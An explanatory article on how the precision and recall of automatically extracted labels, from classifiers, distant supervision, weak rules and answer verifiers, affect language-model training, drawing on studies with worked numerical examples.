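# Precision and recall when automatically extracted labels are used to train language models

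## What extracted labels are, and what precision and recall measure

An extracted label is a judgement that a program, rather than a person, makes about a piece of training data. Language models learn from far more text than people could read, so developers leave much of the labelling to programs. For example, a classifier may score web pages for quality, or a checker may mark solutions to algebra problems right or wrong. These programs make mistakes. Their builders can usually reduce one kind of mistake by allowing more of another, and precision and recall are the standard measures of this trade-off.

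Suppose a team has 10,000 documents, of which 1,000 are good, meaning the team would want to train a model on them, but nobody knows which 1,000. A strict labeller picks 400 documents, of which 380 are good. Precision is the share of picked documents that are good, here 380 of 400, or 95%. Recall is the share of good documents that are picked, here 380 of 1,000, or 38%. A loose labeller picks 1,800 documents, of which 900 are good, so its precision is 50% and its recall is 90%. A bad document that is picked is a false positive, and a good document that is not picked is a false negative. The strict labeller produces 20 false positives and 620 false negatives, while the loose one produces 900 false positives and 100 false negatives.

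The two labellers are often the same program with different settings. A classifier gives each document a score, say from 0 to 1, and the team accepts documents that score above a threshold it chooses.

| Threshold | Picked | Good | Bad | Good ones missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 380 | 20 | 620 | 95% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 300 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 900 | 900 | 100 | 50% | 90% |

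Raising the threshold can never raise recall, because every document that scores above the higher threshold also scores above the lower one. Precision usually rises, but if the classifier gives its highest scores to well-formatted spam, precision is lowest at the strictest threshold.

Precision depends on the pool as well as on the labeller. At the 0.5 threshold, the classifier accepts 90% of the good documents and 10% of the bad ones. In a pool that is half good, it would accept 4,500 good documents and 500 bad ones, for a precision of 90% instead of 50%. Many papers report a false-positive rate, the share of bad examples that a labeller accepts, which doesn't determine precision by itself. Even a false-positive rate of 10% fills half the training set with bad documents in the invented pool.

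### Where the labels come from

Rules and databases were early sources of extracted labels. Distant supervision uses a database of known facts to label sentences. *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* (Mintz, Bills and colleagues, 2009) used 1.8 million facts from Freebase, a public database, to train a program that finds such facts in Wikipedia. If Freebase lists Richmond as a place in Virginia, any sentence that names both is treated as evidence for the relation "location contains". "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" is good evidence. Applied to Nantes and France, the same rule picks up a sentence about the Edict of Nantes and French Protestants, which is a poor example of how people describe location.

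Error rates depend heavily on how strictly the rule matches names to the database. *Simple Large-scale Relation Extraction from Unstructured Text* (2018) compared an existing loose method with a stricter one that matched names against a list specific to each page. In hand-checked samples, the loose method gave 67% false positives and 3% false negatives, while the strict method gave 1% and 39%. Most of the strict method's misses were cases where the database held a closely related relation, "subclass of", which the researchers chose to count separately, so the measured recall depended on how they defined the property. With a different database, Wikidata, the strict method's misses fell to 5% while its false positives stayed near 1%. Precision and recall trade off when a single labeller's threshold changes, but a better labeller or a better source of facts can improve both.

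Most sorting of web text uses classifiers that score documents. A developer trains a small model on examples of wanted and unwanted pages, runs it over the whole collection, which takes little compute, and keeps the pages that score above a threshold.

Larger models can find or grade things when instructed to. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, gave a language model descriptions of five kinds of user reaction, such as rephrasing a request or thanking the chatbot, and prompted it to find them in chat logs. It extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback from a million conversations, though with a precision of only 0.43 and a recall of 0.58 on a hand-annotated sample.

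Verifiers mark a model's answer as right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, sorts them by method. Answer checkers extract the final answer and compare it with a key. Execution-based checkers run the answer, for example a program that has to pass a set of tests. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge an answer against a reference. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative rejects a right one, for example when a checker that compares strings treats "0.5" and "1/2" as different. Here too, the designer has to define the property being labeled first. A correct result reached through faulty steps is a true positive if that property is the correctness of the result, but a false positive if it is the correctness of the reasoning.

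### What each stage of training does with a label

Language models go through several stages of training, and a label does a different job in each:

- In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and the label determines which documents belong to that body.
- In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a smaller set of example answers, and the label selects the answers.
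- In preference training, the model sees two answers to the same request, and the label marks the one to favour over the other.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the label is the reward that makes each answer more or less likely in future.

### The two fates of a missed example

A recall of 60% means that the labeller misses 40% of the good examples. Recall doesn't measure what the pipeline then does with them. If the pipeline drops them, they are missing from the training set. If it treats everything unpicked as a negative example, each of them gets a wrong label.

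In early work on distant supervision, Mintz and colleagues needed examples of unrelated pairs, so they randomly sampled pairs that Freebase did not connect. Some of these pairs would actually be related, but they expected the effect to be small on average. That was a reasonable guess for random pairs, since most things are unrelated, but it is a worse guess for two names in the same sentence. *Knowing False Negatives* (Hao, Yu and Hu, 2021) cites a count in which more than 70% of the people in Freebase had no birthplace on record. A sentence that states where one of these people was born could therefore enter the training data as an example of no relation.

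*Empirical Analysis of Unlabeled Entity Problem in Named Entity Recognition* (Li, Liu and Shi, 2020) measures the difference most cleanly, on the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. The researchers took two well-annotated datasets, deleted between 10% and 90% of the labels at random, and trained the same models in two ways. Ordinary training counts a name without a label as "not a name". The adjusted version leaves the deleted names out of the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. On one dataset of news text, ordinary training with 40% of the labels gone lowered the F1 score (a single figure that combines precision and recall) of an older type of neural network by 33%. With the adjusted loss, the same network's score fell by 32% when 80% of the labels were gone. Labels with a recall of 60% therefore did about as much damage under ordinary training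 as labels with a recall of 20% did under the adjusted loss. F1 still fell with the adjusted loss when a large share of the labels was missing, but starting from BERT, a pretrained language model, roughly halved that drop.

In *Revisiting DocRED*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022) found the same contrast in relation extraction. They relabelled 30% of the true relations in a dataset as "no relation". F1 fell from 90.9 to 68.5 when the model also trained on the "no relation" examples, but just from 96.8 to 96.5 when it was trained and tested only on pairs still marked as related. The 22-point fall overstates the harm to the model, because Tan and colleagues also altered the test labels, so some correct predictions will have counted as errors.

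The harm looks much smaller in search. A retrieval model learns to rank passages by their relevance to a query. Its training data pairs each query with a relevant passage and, typically, a dozen or two "hard negatives", which are similar-looking passages that nobody marked as relevant. Some of these hard negatives do answer the query. According to *ARHN* (2026), a paper on relabelling such passages, training on them produces conflicting updates that push the model away from relevant text. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a cheap language model and then a stronger one to find these passages, and compared ways of handling them. The scores below measure ranking quality from 0 to 1, averaged over 16 datasets.

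| Treatment of the missed passages | E5 (base) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as negatives | 0.508 | 0.504 |
| Dropped | 0.511 | 0.502 |
| Relabelled as positives | 0.515 | 0.518 |

Dropping the wrong negatives changed the scores by at most 0.003, raising E5's and slightly lowering Qwen2.5-7B's. Relabelling them as positives added a further 0.004 for E5, a little over half of its total gain, and accounted for all of Qwen2.5-7B's gain. This suggests that the missing positives hurt the scores here at least as much as the wrong negatives did, perhaps partly because 58% of the affected queries had only one wrong negative in their list.

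In reinforcement learning, the effect of a miss (a correct answer that the verifier rejects) depends on the rewards given to the other answers to the same question. In the widely used method GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes several answers to a question, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose four of eight answers are right, and the verifier rejects one of those four over its format. The average reward is 3/8, so the rejected answer is below average, and training makes it less likely, just as it does the four wrong answers. If the verifier rejects all eight, every reward equals the average and the group has no effect on the model, so the four correct answers are lost as training examples.

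Wrong negatives are sometimes repairable. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey methods that treat an unmarked example as unknown instead of negative. Their central quantity, the label frequency *c*, is the share of true positives that carry a label, which is recall under another name. If every positive example has the same chance *c* of getting its label, and no negative ever gets one, then for an example *x*

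Pr(*x* has a label) = *c* × Pr(*x* is positive).

A classifier trained to treat blanks as negatives will therefore give scores that are too low but in the right order, and dividing by *c* corrects them. At a recall of 40%, a score of 0.2 means a true probability of 0.5. The formula may also explain part of the sharp drop that Li and colleagues saw on the news dataset, where their BERT model's F1 was 79.0 with half the labels deleted and 63.8 with 60% deleted. Once recall is below 50%, even an unmistakable name should score under 0.5, so the model chooses "not a name".

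### Random and systematic error

The correction works only if the misses are random. In practice they often follow a pattern. Bekker and Davis give the example of medical records, where a patient with mild symptoms is less likely to have a diagnosis on file. A model trained on those records, with missing diagnoses treated as negatives, will tend to learn that mild cases are healthy.

Gupta and Joshi distinguish random verifier errors, which depend on nothing about the question or answer except whether the answer is actually correct, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the answer, such as its format. For example, a checker that loses one verdict in twenty to a network fault makes random errors, which mostly cancel over many answers.

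Weak software tests make systematic errors. A wrong program that passes them once will pass every time, so training keeps rewarding the same mistake. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on programming tasks from MBPP, a public collection with about three tests per task. Zhang used the original tests to reward one group of models and a much larger set, about 105 per task, to reward another. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two groups ended only 0.20 points apart on held-out tasks, so the persistent errors did little measurable harm over 400 training steps. Other systematic errors do far more harm. Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted several types of error in controlled experiments, and training slowed, stalled or collapsed depending on the type.

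Precision and recall count errors without regard to what the errors have in common, so they don't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Suppose two labellers both have a precision of 95%, but one wrongly accepts a mix of unrelated bad pages, while the other's wrongly accepted pages are all advertisements written like encyclopaedia articles. The second labeller's errors would consistently train a model to write advertisements.

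### Why better labels do not always train better models

Label accuracy and downstream quality, meaning how well the trained model performs, are separate measurements. Gupta and Joshi collect several cases in which greater accuracy brought little or no improvement in the trained model. One verifier, xVerify, was far more accurate than a common rule-based checker at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but using it to supply rewards improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test of judges, but training with it produced better models. These results come from studies with different models and budgets, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

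When there is no answer key, the model can answer each question many times, with its most common answer serving as the key. At the start of one such run, only 37% of these keys were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so they seldom matched a wrong key and correctly received a reward of zero.

Accuracy can therefore mislead in three ways. It weights every error equally, although some errors never reach the model and others repeat thousands of times. Researchers usually measure it on a fixed sample, but in reinforcement learning the answers change as the model learns. It also doesn't measure the quantity of data. The strict labeller's 400 documents may be 95% good and still be too few, or too similar, for the model to learn what it would have learned from the other 620.

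The team therefore has no obvious threshold for its 10,000 documents, and there are four views on what it should do. One is that precision matters more, because a model learns more from a small clean set than from a large doubtful one. Another is that recall matters more, because training can average over many mistakes but cannot recover examples that the labeller threw away. A third is that the threshold should depend on how long the model will be trained, since a set that suits a short run may be too small for a long one. The fourth is that the team should drop the threshold and keep doubtful examples in the training set with less weight.

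## The case for precision: a small set of clean labels

A team that puts precision first would train on the strict labeller's 400 documents, or label a few hundred by hand, and ignore the rest. A model with enough parameters can memorise every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, so mistakes don't necessarily average out. Pretraining has also given the model most of the knowledge a typical task needs, so later training mainly has to show it which part to use. A few correct examples can do that. If this is true, another thousand doubtful labels will teach the model little except their mistakes.

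### Memorised mistakes

Models can memorise wrong labels. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small language models from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of which had a random wrong answer. The finished model reproduced the first digit of almost all the wrong answers and still got the first digit right on almost all new sums. By step 4,000 it had learned addition well enough to give the correct answer even to the sums with wrong labels, and it started to memorise the wrong answers only after step 5,000. Error rates of 2% and 10% gave similar results, though Du and colleagues expect that a high enough rate would ruin performance on new sums.

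Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained much simpler networks on addition modulo 113, where the count returns to zero after 112, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. At 80%, the memorised labels badly corrupted the network's answers to new problems, but the network had still learned the rule. Liu and Lu recovered almost perfect answers by keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. They could do this because mathematicians know what a solution to modular addition looks like. A more general way of separating the rule from the memorised labels worked less well. A team training a language model has only general methods, so the team can make only limited use of a rule that the model has learned but doesn't express.

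The two studies differ on when networks memorise wrong labels, which matters because a common remedy is to stop training before memorisation begins. That would have worked in *Reason to Rote*, by Du and colleagues, but Liu and Lu's networks fitted the wrong labels slightly sooner than the right ones. In those runs, every update used the whole training set. Language models train on small batches, so the pattern in *Reason to Rote* is probably closer to practice.

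Memorisation is therefore a good reason to reject a labeller with 20% precision, but a poor reason to reject one with 95% precision. This conclusion applies only to random errors, the kind both studies introduced.

### How few examples are enough

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) popularized the idea that a thousand examples can be enough. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 of these from web forums and how-to articles and wrote most of the rest themselves. Human raters found the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and tended to prefer them to those of a same-sized model trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people.

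Part of the LIMA training set was selected with a strict extracted label. For the question site Stack Exchange, a program accepted only top answers with a score of at least 10, and rejected any that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096 or written in the first person. In a separate test, a smaller model trained on 2,000 answers that passed such filters scored about 0.5 points higher, on a six-point scale, than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. This is good evidence that cleaner examples are better at equal numbers, but it doesn't show whether a small clean set beats a large noisy one.

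*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) narrowed the hypothesis. It found that about 100 examples were enough to set the format of a model's answers, but accuracy at mathematics, coding and multi-step questions kept rising as a power of the number of examples. They also trained one model on the LIMA set and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of test problems, and the mathematics model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, it preferred those of the LIMA model 84.4% of the time. Preference ratings like those in the original study can therefore fail to show a large gap in ability.

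*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest recent result for small sets. Trained on 817 worked solutions, its model scored 57.1% on AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, compared with 6.5% for earlier models fine-tuned on about 100 times as much data. Ye and colleagues say the model must already have learned the relevant mathematics in pretraining. They chose the problems from tens of millions, mostly for difficulty, by discarding those that existing models could solve easily.

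More data still helped in other groups' experiments. *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) trained models on between 1,000 and 500,000 solutions written by a stronger model. Performance rose steadily with the number of solutions, even when they were picked at random, and choosing difficult and varied ones helped further. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million examples, and it outperformed the same model trained on the LIMO set. In reinforcement learning, however, *LIMR* (2025) reported that training on 1,389 selected problems matched or beat training on the full set of 8,523.

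These comparisons don't isolate the effect of precision, because they vary the number, difficulty and usefulness of the examples far more than the share with wrong labels. They do bear on the premise that the knowledge is already in the model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes that premise measurable. It defines the complexity of a task, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that brings the model to a given score, counting any training data or new parameters as part of the program. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. But models fresh from pretraining typically needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, while models that had been through later stages of training needed far less. A few examples may be enough largely because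 earlier training, on many more examples, has made the skill easy to elicit.

### Clean labels against weak labels

Weak supervision provides the most direct test of the precision view. A team writes simple rules, such as marking every review that contains the word "good" as positive, and trains a model on the labels the rules produce. These weak labels are cheap but often wrong, while clean labels, which usually come from people, cost more and are nearly always right.

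Researchers have developed elaborate methods for training on weak labels. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, noticed that these methods also used clean labels, often thousands of them, to choose settings and to decide when to stop training. A team with those labels could simply train on them. Zhu and colleagues compared that option with five methods:

- Plain fine-tuning treats the weak labels as if they were correct.
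- L2R gives each weakly labelled example a weight, chosen so that the model does best on the clean examples.
- MLC uses a second model, guided by the clean examples, to correct the weak labels.
- BOND trains the model in rounds, using its own predictions as new labels.
- COSINE does the same, and adds a term to the loss that pulls similar examples together and pushes different ones apart.

All five started from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and ran on eight English datasets covering topics, sentiment, question types, relations and names. Without clean examples to tune on, L2R and MLC cannot run at all, and the other methods did no better than the weak labels. With a small clean set, the methods did better than the weak labels, and most of the benefit came by about 30 examples per class.

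Training directly on the same clean examples usually worked better still. COSINE, one of the best of the five methods, did better when there were fewer than five clean examples per class, but from about 10 per class, direct training did better on most of the classification datasets. Direct training needed more examples to beat COSINE at finding names, with 50 clean sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other. Even 400 is only 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled sentences that COSINE trained on.

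Zhu and colleagues then combined the two kinds of label in the simplest way: they fine-tuned on the weak labels, then on the clean ones. This matched or beat L2R and COSINE, even when those methods were also followed by fine-tuning on the clean labels. Once there were 50 clean examples per class, or 500 clean sentences for recognizing names, starting with weak labels improved performance by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

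Two further experiments help explain the result. In the first, versions of RoBERTa pretrained on only 1 million or 10 million words copied the weak labels' mistakes. The full version, pretrained on about 100 billion words, did better on the clean test labels than on the weak ones early in training, then drifted towards the mistakes. Pretraining seems to supply knowledge that helps a model resist bad labels, as the precision view holds, but this also makes bad labels less dangerous. The second experiment varied how often the clean labels agreed with the weak ones. Performance was best at around 50% agreement and dropped substantially above 70%, so the clean labels were most valuable where they contradicted the weak ones.

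### Which tasks change the verdict

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the standard datasets were too easy. They reproduced the earlier results on those datasets, then built harder ones. For each dataset, they measured how many clean labels were needed for training on clean labels alone to match the better of two alternatives: training on weak labels only, or on weak labels and then the same clean ones. On four of six older datasets, fewer than 200 clean labels were enough.

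| Task | Classes | Clean labels needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Banking77: what a bank customer wants | 77 | more than 1,000 |
| Amazon31: which category a reviewed product belongs to | 31 | more than 1,000 |
| Claude9: unfair clauses in terms of service | 9 | not reached with 200 |
| ChemProt: chemical–protein relations, original rules | 10 | about 800 |
| ChemProt, improved rules | 10 | about 1,600 |

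Some of the difference comes from how the labels are counted, since 10 clean labels per class is already 770 labels for Banking77. The comparisons also differ. In the one that produced the figure of 10 per class, COSINE used the clean labels only for tuning, whereas here the weakly trained model also trains on them.

Claude9 has a more serious problem. More than 90% of its sentences belong to a single class, so a typical random sample of 200 would contain fewer than 20 examples of the eight kinds of unfair clause combined, and may contain none of the rarer kinds. A rule can search thousands of sentences for these. With all 200 clean labels, the model that had started on weak labels reached an F1 of 0.58, averaged over the classes, against 0.35 for the model that had only the clean ones.

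For ChemProt, Zhang, Cai and colleagues rewrote the labeling rules with help from a doctoral student who knew the chemistry and biology. The share of weak labels that were correct rose from 55% to 63%, while the rules' coverage, the share of examples they label, fell from 86% to 81%. Clean labels alone then needed about twice as many examples to catch up, so the weak labels had become more useful even though there were fewer of them.

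Both papers support training on clean labels when a team has them. Whether the team should train on weak labels first depends mostly on whether the clean set has enough examples of every class.

### Picking the cleaner part of a weak set

A team with few or no clean labels can still favour precision by discarding the weak labels that look least reliable. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, did this with a measure called the cut statistic, which rests on the idea that similar examples usually have the same label. It works as follows:

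1. A pretrained model such as BERT turns each weakly labelled example into a vector, so that similar texts lie close together.
2. The procedure links each example to its 20 nearest neighbours, and gives closer neighbours more weight.
3. It calls a link "cut" if the two examples have different weak labels, and adds up the weights of each example's cut links. Call the total *J*.
4. It works out what *J* would be if someone had dealt out the labels at random in the same overall proportions. This gives an expected value *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*.
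5. It scores the example as *Z* = (*J* − *μ*) / *σ*, ranks all the examples, and keeps a chosen share with the lowest scores.

Suppose half of all reviews have the label "positive", and one positive review has exactly 20 neighbours at equal distances. If labels were random, an average of 10 neighbours would have a different label from the review, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The method would probably keep the review if only 3 neighbours had a different label (*Z* ≈ −3.1) and remove it if 12 did (*Z* ≈ +0.9). Step 4 matters when one label is very common, because neighbours would then often share a label by chance.

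Lang and colleagues tested this on seven text datasets, with five ways of combining the rules' votes and two pretrained models, for a total of 70 combinations. They used clean validation examples to choose how much of the labeled data to keep, from 10% to 100%. Selecting data this way beat using all of it in 61 of the 70 combinations, and the average gain was 3.65 percentage points. The largest gain was on a relation dataset, where accuracy rose from 72.0% to 91.1%. For a team without validation examples, keeping 60% was the best default, with a median gain of 1.7 points.

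They also derived a limit on the harm that label noise does. For a task with two classes, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the trained model's error above the best achievable is at most about

1 / (1 − *α* − *γ*) × √(*C* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of labelled examples, *α* is the share of positive labels that are wrong (one minus precision), *γ* is the share of negative labels that are wrong, and *C* depends on the type of model and the balance of the classes. Dropping examples makes the square root larger, and cleaner labels make the first factor smaller. Suppose *α* and *γ* are both 0.3, and keeping 60% of the data lowers both to 0.2. The limit falls by about 14%. If they start at 0.1 and fall to 0.05, it rises by about 15%. Strictness pays when the labels are bad, and can cost more than it gains when they are already good. The derivation assumes that, within each class,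 the errors have nothing to do with the features that the model learns from, which keyword rules often violate.

Choosing the share to keep also requires clean labels. The validation sets contained over 2,500 examples on average. Although 100 were enough to make the choice, that is 50 per class on a two-class task, and according to Zhu and colleagues' results, a team with that many clean labels should train on them.

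### Keeping only the labels that two methods agree on

Another test of reliability is whether unrelated labellers agree. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team used this test in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* to train process reward models, which mark each step of a solution as right or wrong. They labelled steps automatically in two ways. The Monte Carlo method has a model continue the solution eight times from a given step, and counts the step as correct if any continuation reaches the right final answer. However, a model can reach the right answer from a wrong step. The other method asks a large language model to judge each step directly.

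| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Finding the wrong step | Choosing the best of 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The human labels gave the best score at finding wrong steps, with less than a third of the data. The team then kept only those of the 860,000 solutions where both automatic methods put the error in the same place, which discarded about 60%. The model trained on the remainder was much better at finding wrong steps than the Monte Carlo model, and about as good as the one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter therefore saved training compute but didn't clearly improve on the judge's labels alone, and both methods still had to label every solution. In a later run, the same rule halved a set of 3 million and improved results. The team's released 7-billion-parameter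 model, trained on filtered labels, scored 73.5 at finding wrong steps, compared with 56.5 for the model trained on human labels.

On the task of choosing the best of eight answers, it made little difference whether models were trained on the filtered or unfiltered set. All the models in the table scored below a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2, but the released model scored 67.6. The test checks only final answers, so a correct answer gets full credit even if one of its steps is faulty.

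When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues instead tightened the threshold on the Monte Carlo labels alone, requiring more of the eight continuations to succeed before they counted a step as correct, the models got worse. The likely reason is that a stricter threshold turns correct but difficult steps into negative examples, whereas the agreement rule drops rejected solutions entirely.

### What the view assumes

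The case for a small clean set depends on being able to get one. Labelling 10 examples for each of four news topics takes an afternoon. But in the invented pool of 10,000 documents, where one in ten is good, a person would have to read about 3,800 at random to find 380 good ones, as many as the strict labeller found. Specialist tasks also need specialist labellers, although writing rules can take similar expertise, as with Claude9, whose rules were written by a law student.

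The case also depends on the clean examples being representative of the task. Zhu and colleagues drew theirs at random from human-labelled data, but the examples a strict labeller picks may be atypical, even if their labels are correct. If the strict and loose labellers are the same classifier at two thresholds, the loose one will also agree with every label the strict one picks. Clean labels were so useful after weak ones because they contradicted some of them.

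Selection by agreement has the same weakness. The cut statistic favours examples that resemble their neighbours, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that it may keep mainly the easy ones. They add that keyword rules have already biased the full set. The LIMA filter removed every short answer from its Stack Exchange examples, including the good ones, and strict filters for web text can exclude whole styles of writing. Lang and colleagues recommend testing the trained model on clean labels from the full range of inputs, so even a team that relies on strict selection needs some labels chosen another way.

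## The case for recall: many imperfect labels

A team that prioritizes recall would loosen the threshold to accept more examples and rely on training to average out the mistakes, because random mistakes largely cancel while correct labels reinforce one another. A large set of poor labels can therefore teach a model more than a small set of good ones, and a short calculation shows how large the set must be. This calculation applies to labels that a model learns to predict. In pretraining, a false positive is a bad document rather than a wrong label, so the case for unfiltered web text needs separate evidence.

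### What a noisy label is worth

Write the two classes as +1 and −1, and suppose a labeller flips each label with probability *e*. An example whose true label is *y* gets the label *y* with probability 1 − *e* and −*y* with probability *e*, so its average label is

(1 − *e*) × *y* + *e* × (−*y*) = (1 − 2*e*) × *y*.

Random errors in a fraction *e* of the labels, where *e* is less than half, don't reverse the signal but multiply it by 1 − 2*e*. Suppose half of all web pages are good, but 55% of those that contain a certain word are. If the labeller flips a quarter of the labels, 52.5% of the pages with that word are labelled "good", and the word's advantage falls from 5 points to 2.5. Detecting half the advantage takes four times as many labels, because the random scatter in an average of *n* labels shrinks as 1/√*n*. In general, *n* noisy labels carry about as much information as *n*(1 −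 2*e*)² clean ones.

This assumes that every example has the same chance of a flip, whatever its class or content, and that the clean signal is weak, as it is for a word that shifts the odds by only a few points. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) give the exact result in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*: a random flip leaves at most (1 − 2*e*)² of the information a clean label carries about a pattern, and the share comes close to that maximum only when the signal is weak. When the clean label carries a full bit, the remaining share is 1 − *H*(*e*), where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*). The table compares three sets of labels by both measures.

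| Labels | Accuracy | Worth in clean labels, weak signal | Worth in clean labels, full bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95% | 8,100 | 7,100 |
| 60,000 | 75% | 15,000 | 11,300 |
| 60,000 | 68% | 7,800 | 5,700 |

The large set is worth far more than the small one at 75% accuracy but slightly less at 68%, because a label's value is proportional to the square of the signal, and the seven-point drop halves that value. The choice of measure only moves the break-even accuracy from about 68% to about 70%.

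*Who Said What* (2017) checked the full-bit version on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with labels that were right 20% of the time. For ten classes, the formula predicts that 60,000 such labels are worth about 1,148 clean ones. In practice, about 1,000 clean labels gave similar results.

Lang and colleagues derived a limit on error that can favour either a larger, noisier set of labels or a smaller, cleaner one. If a share *e* of the labels in each class is wrong, the limit for *n* labels is the same as for *n*(1 − 2*e*)² clean ones. It favours the larger set when extra labels are plentiful and their accuracy is well above chance.

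### How much random error a learner can survive

Angluin and Laird (1988) proved in *Learning From Noisy Examples* that a learner can overcome any rate of random error below one half. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of luggage searches, some of which are wrong. The official has a finite list of possible rules and chooses the one that disagrees with the fewest results.

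If a share *e* of the results is wrong, the correct rule disagrees with a share *e* of them. A rule that misjudges a share *d* of travellers disagrees with *e* + *d*(1 − 2*e*). With *e* at 25% and *d* at 10%, the two rules disagree with 25% and 30% of the results. That gap is 5 points, compared with 10 if the searches were perfect, but after enough searches the correct rule still has the fewest disagreements. Angluin and Laird showed that the official doesn't need to know the error rate in advance. Their proof shows how many examples are enough, but they also showed that finding the best rule can take an impractical amount of computation, even when the rules are simple.

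Neural networks have tolerated very high rates of random label error in experiments. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added more and more images with random labels. With 100 random labels for every clean one, a network still classified 91% of MNIST digits correctly, although only about 11 in every 101 labels were right, about one more than chance would give. With 10 random labels per clean one, accuracy was 85% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a network trained with five random labels per clean one had the right answer among its top five guesses 70% of the time.

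These results roughly fit the formula, which implies that sets giving equal accuracy should be worth the same number of clean labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed 2,000 clean labels when Rolnick and colleagues added 10 random labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when they added 50. The first set has 22,000 labels with an average signal of 1/11, so it is worth 22,000/11², or about 180 clean labels. The second has 510,000 labels with an average signal of 1/51, so it is worth about 200.

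Rolnick and colleagues attribute this tolerance to the way training averages the updates from a batch of examples, which makes the updates from random labels roughly cancel. Consistent with this, larger batches made the networks more robust. The networks also tolerated wrong labels that favoured particular classes, until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, later proved that, with enough data, some deep networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as random errors affect less than (*K* − 1)/*K* of the labels, where *K* is the number of classes. With ten classes, the limit is 90%.

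In Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, clean labels always did better than the same number of noisy labels, so the argument for noisy labels depends on having many more of them. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) tested this with labels that no person had checked. Replacing each clean CIFAR-10 image with one noisy image leaves fewer correct labels, but replacing it with ten raised accuracy because the number of correct labels grew even as the error rate rose.

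### When the errors point the same way

In all of Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, the wrong label could depend on an image's class but not on the image itself. Angluin and Laird give a small example of what happens without that condition, which can be restated in terms of documents. Suppose every document in a pool is good, and 10% are of kind A and 90% of kind B. The labeller wrongly rejects 60% of kind A and 48% of kind B. The correct rule, which accepts both kinds, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while a rule that accepts only kind B disagrees with 47.2%. The learner will choose the wrong rule because it disagrees with fewer labels, and adding more labels makes that choice more certain.

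Errors in one direction do harm at much lower rates too. Suppose half the forum posts in a collection are good, and a labeller accepts all of those but also a tenth of the bad ones. Its labels are 95% accurate, yet 55% of posts get the label "good" however many it labels. If a model estimates the share of good posts from *n* such labels, its expected squared error is about

*b*² + *s*²/*n*,

where *b* is the bias, here 0.05, and *s* is the standard deviation of a single label, about 0.5. More labels shrink only the second term. A hundred clean labels would give a squared error of 0.5²/100, or 0.0025, which is exactly *b*². For this purpose, then, even a million of these labels are worth no more than 100 clean ones, whereas 10,000 labels with the same accuracy and random errors were worth 8,100.

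The harm from label errors depends on which pages are mislabeled. A model would still rank pages correctly if the errors were spread evenly over all bad pages, but it would learn to overrate forum posts if the errors were confined to them.

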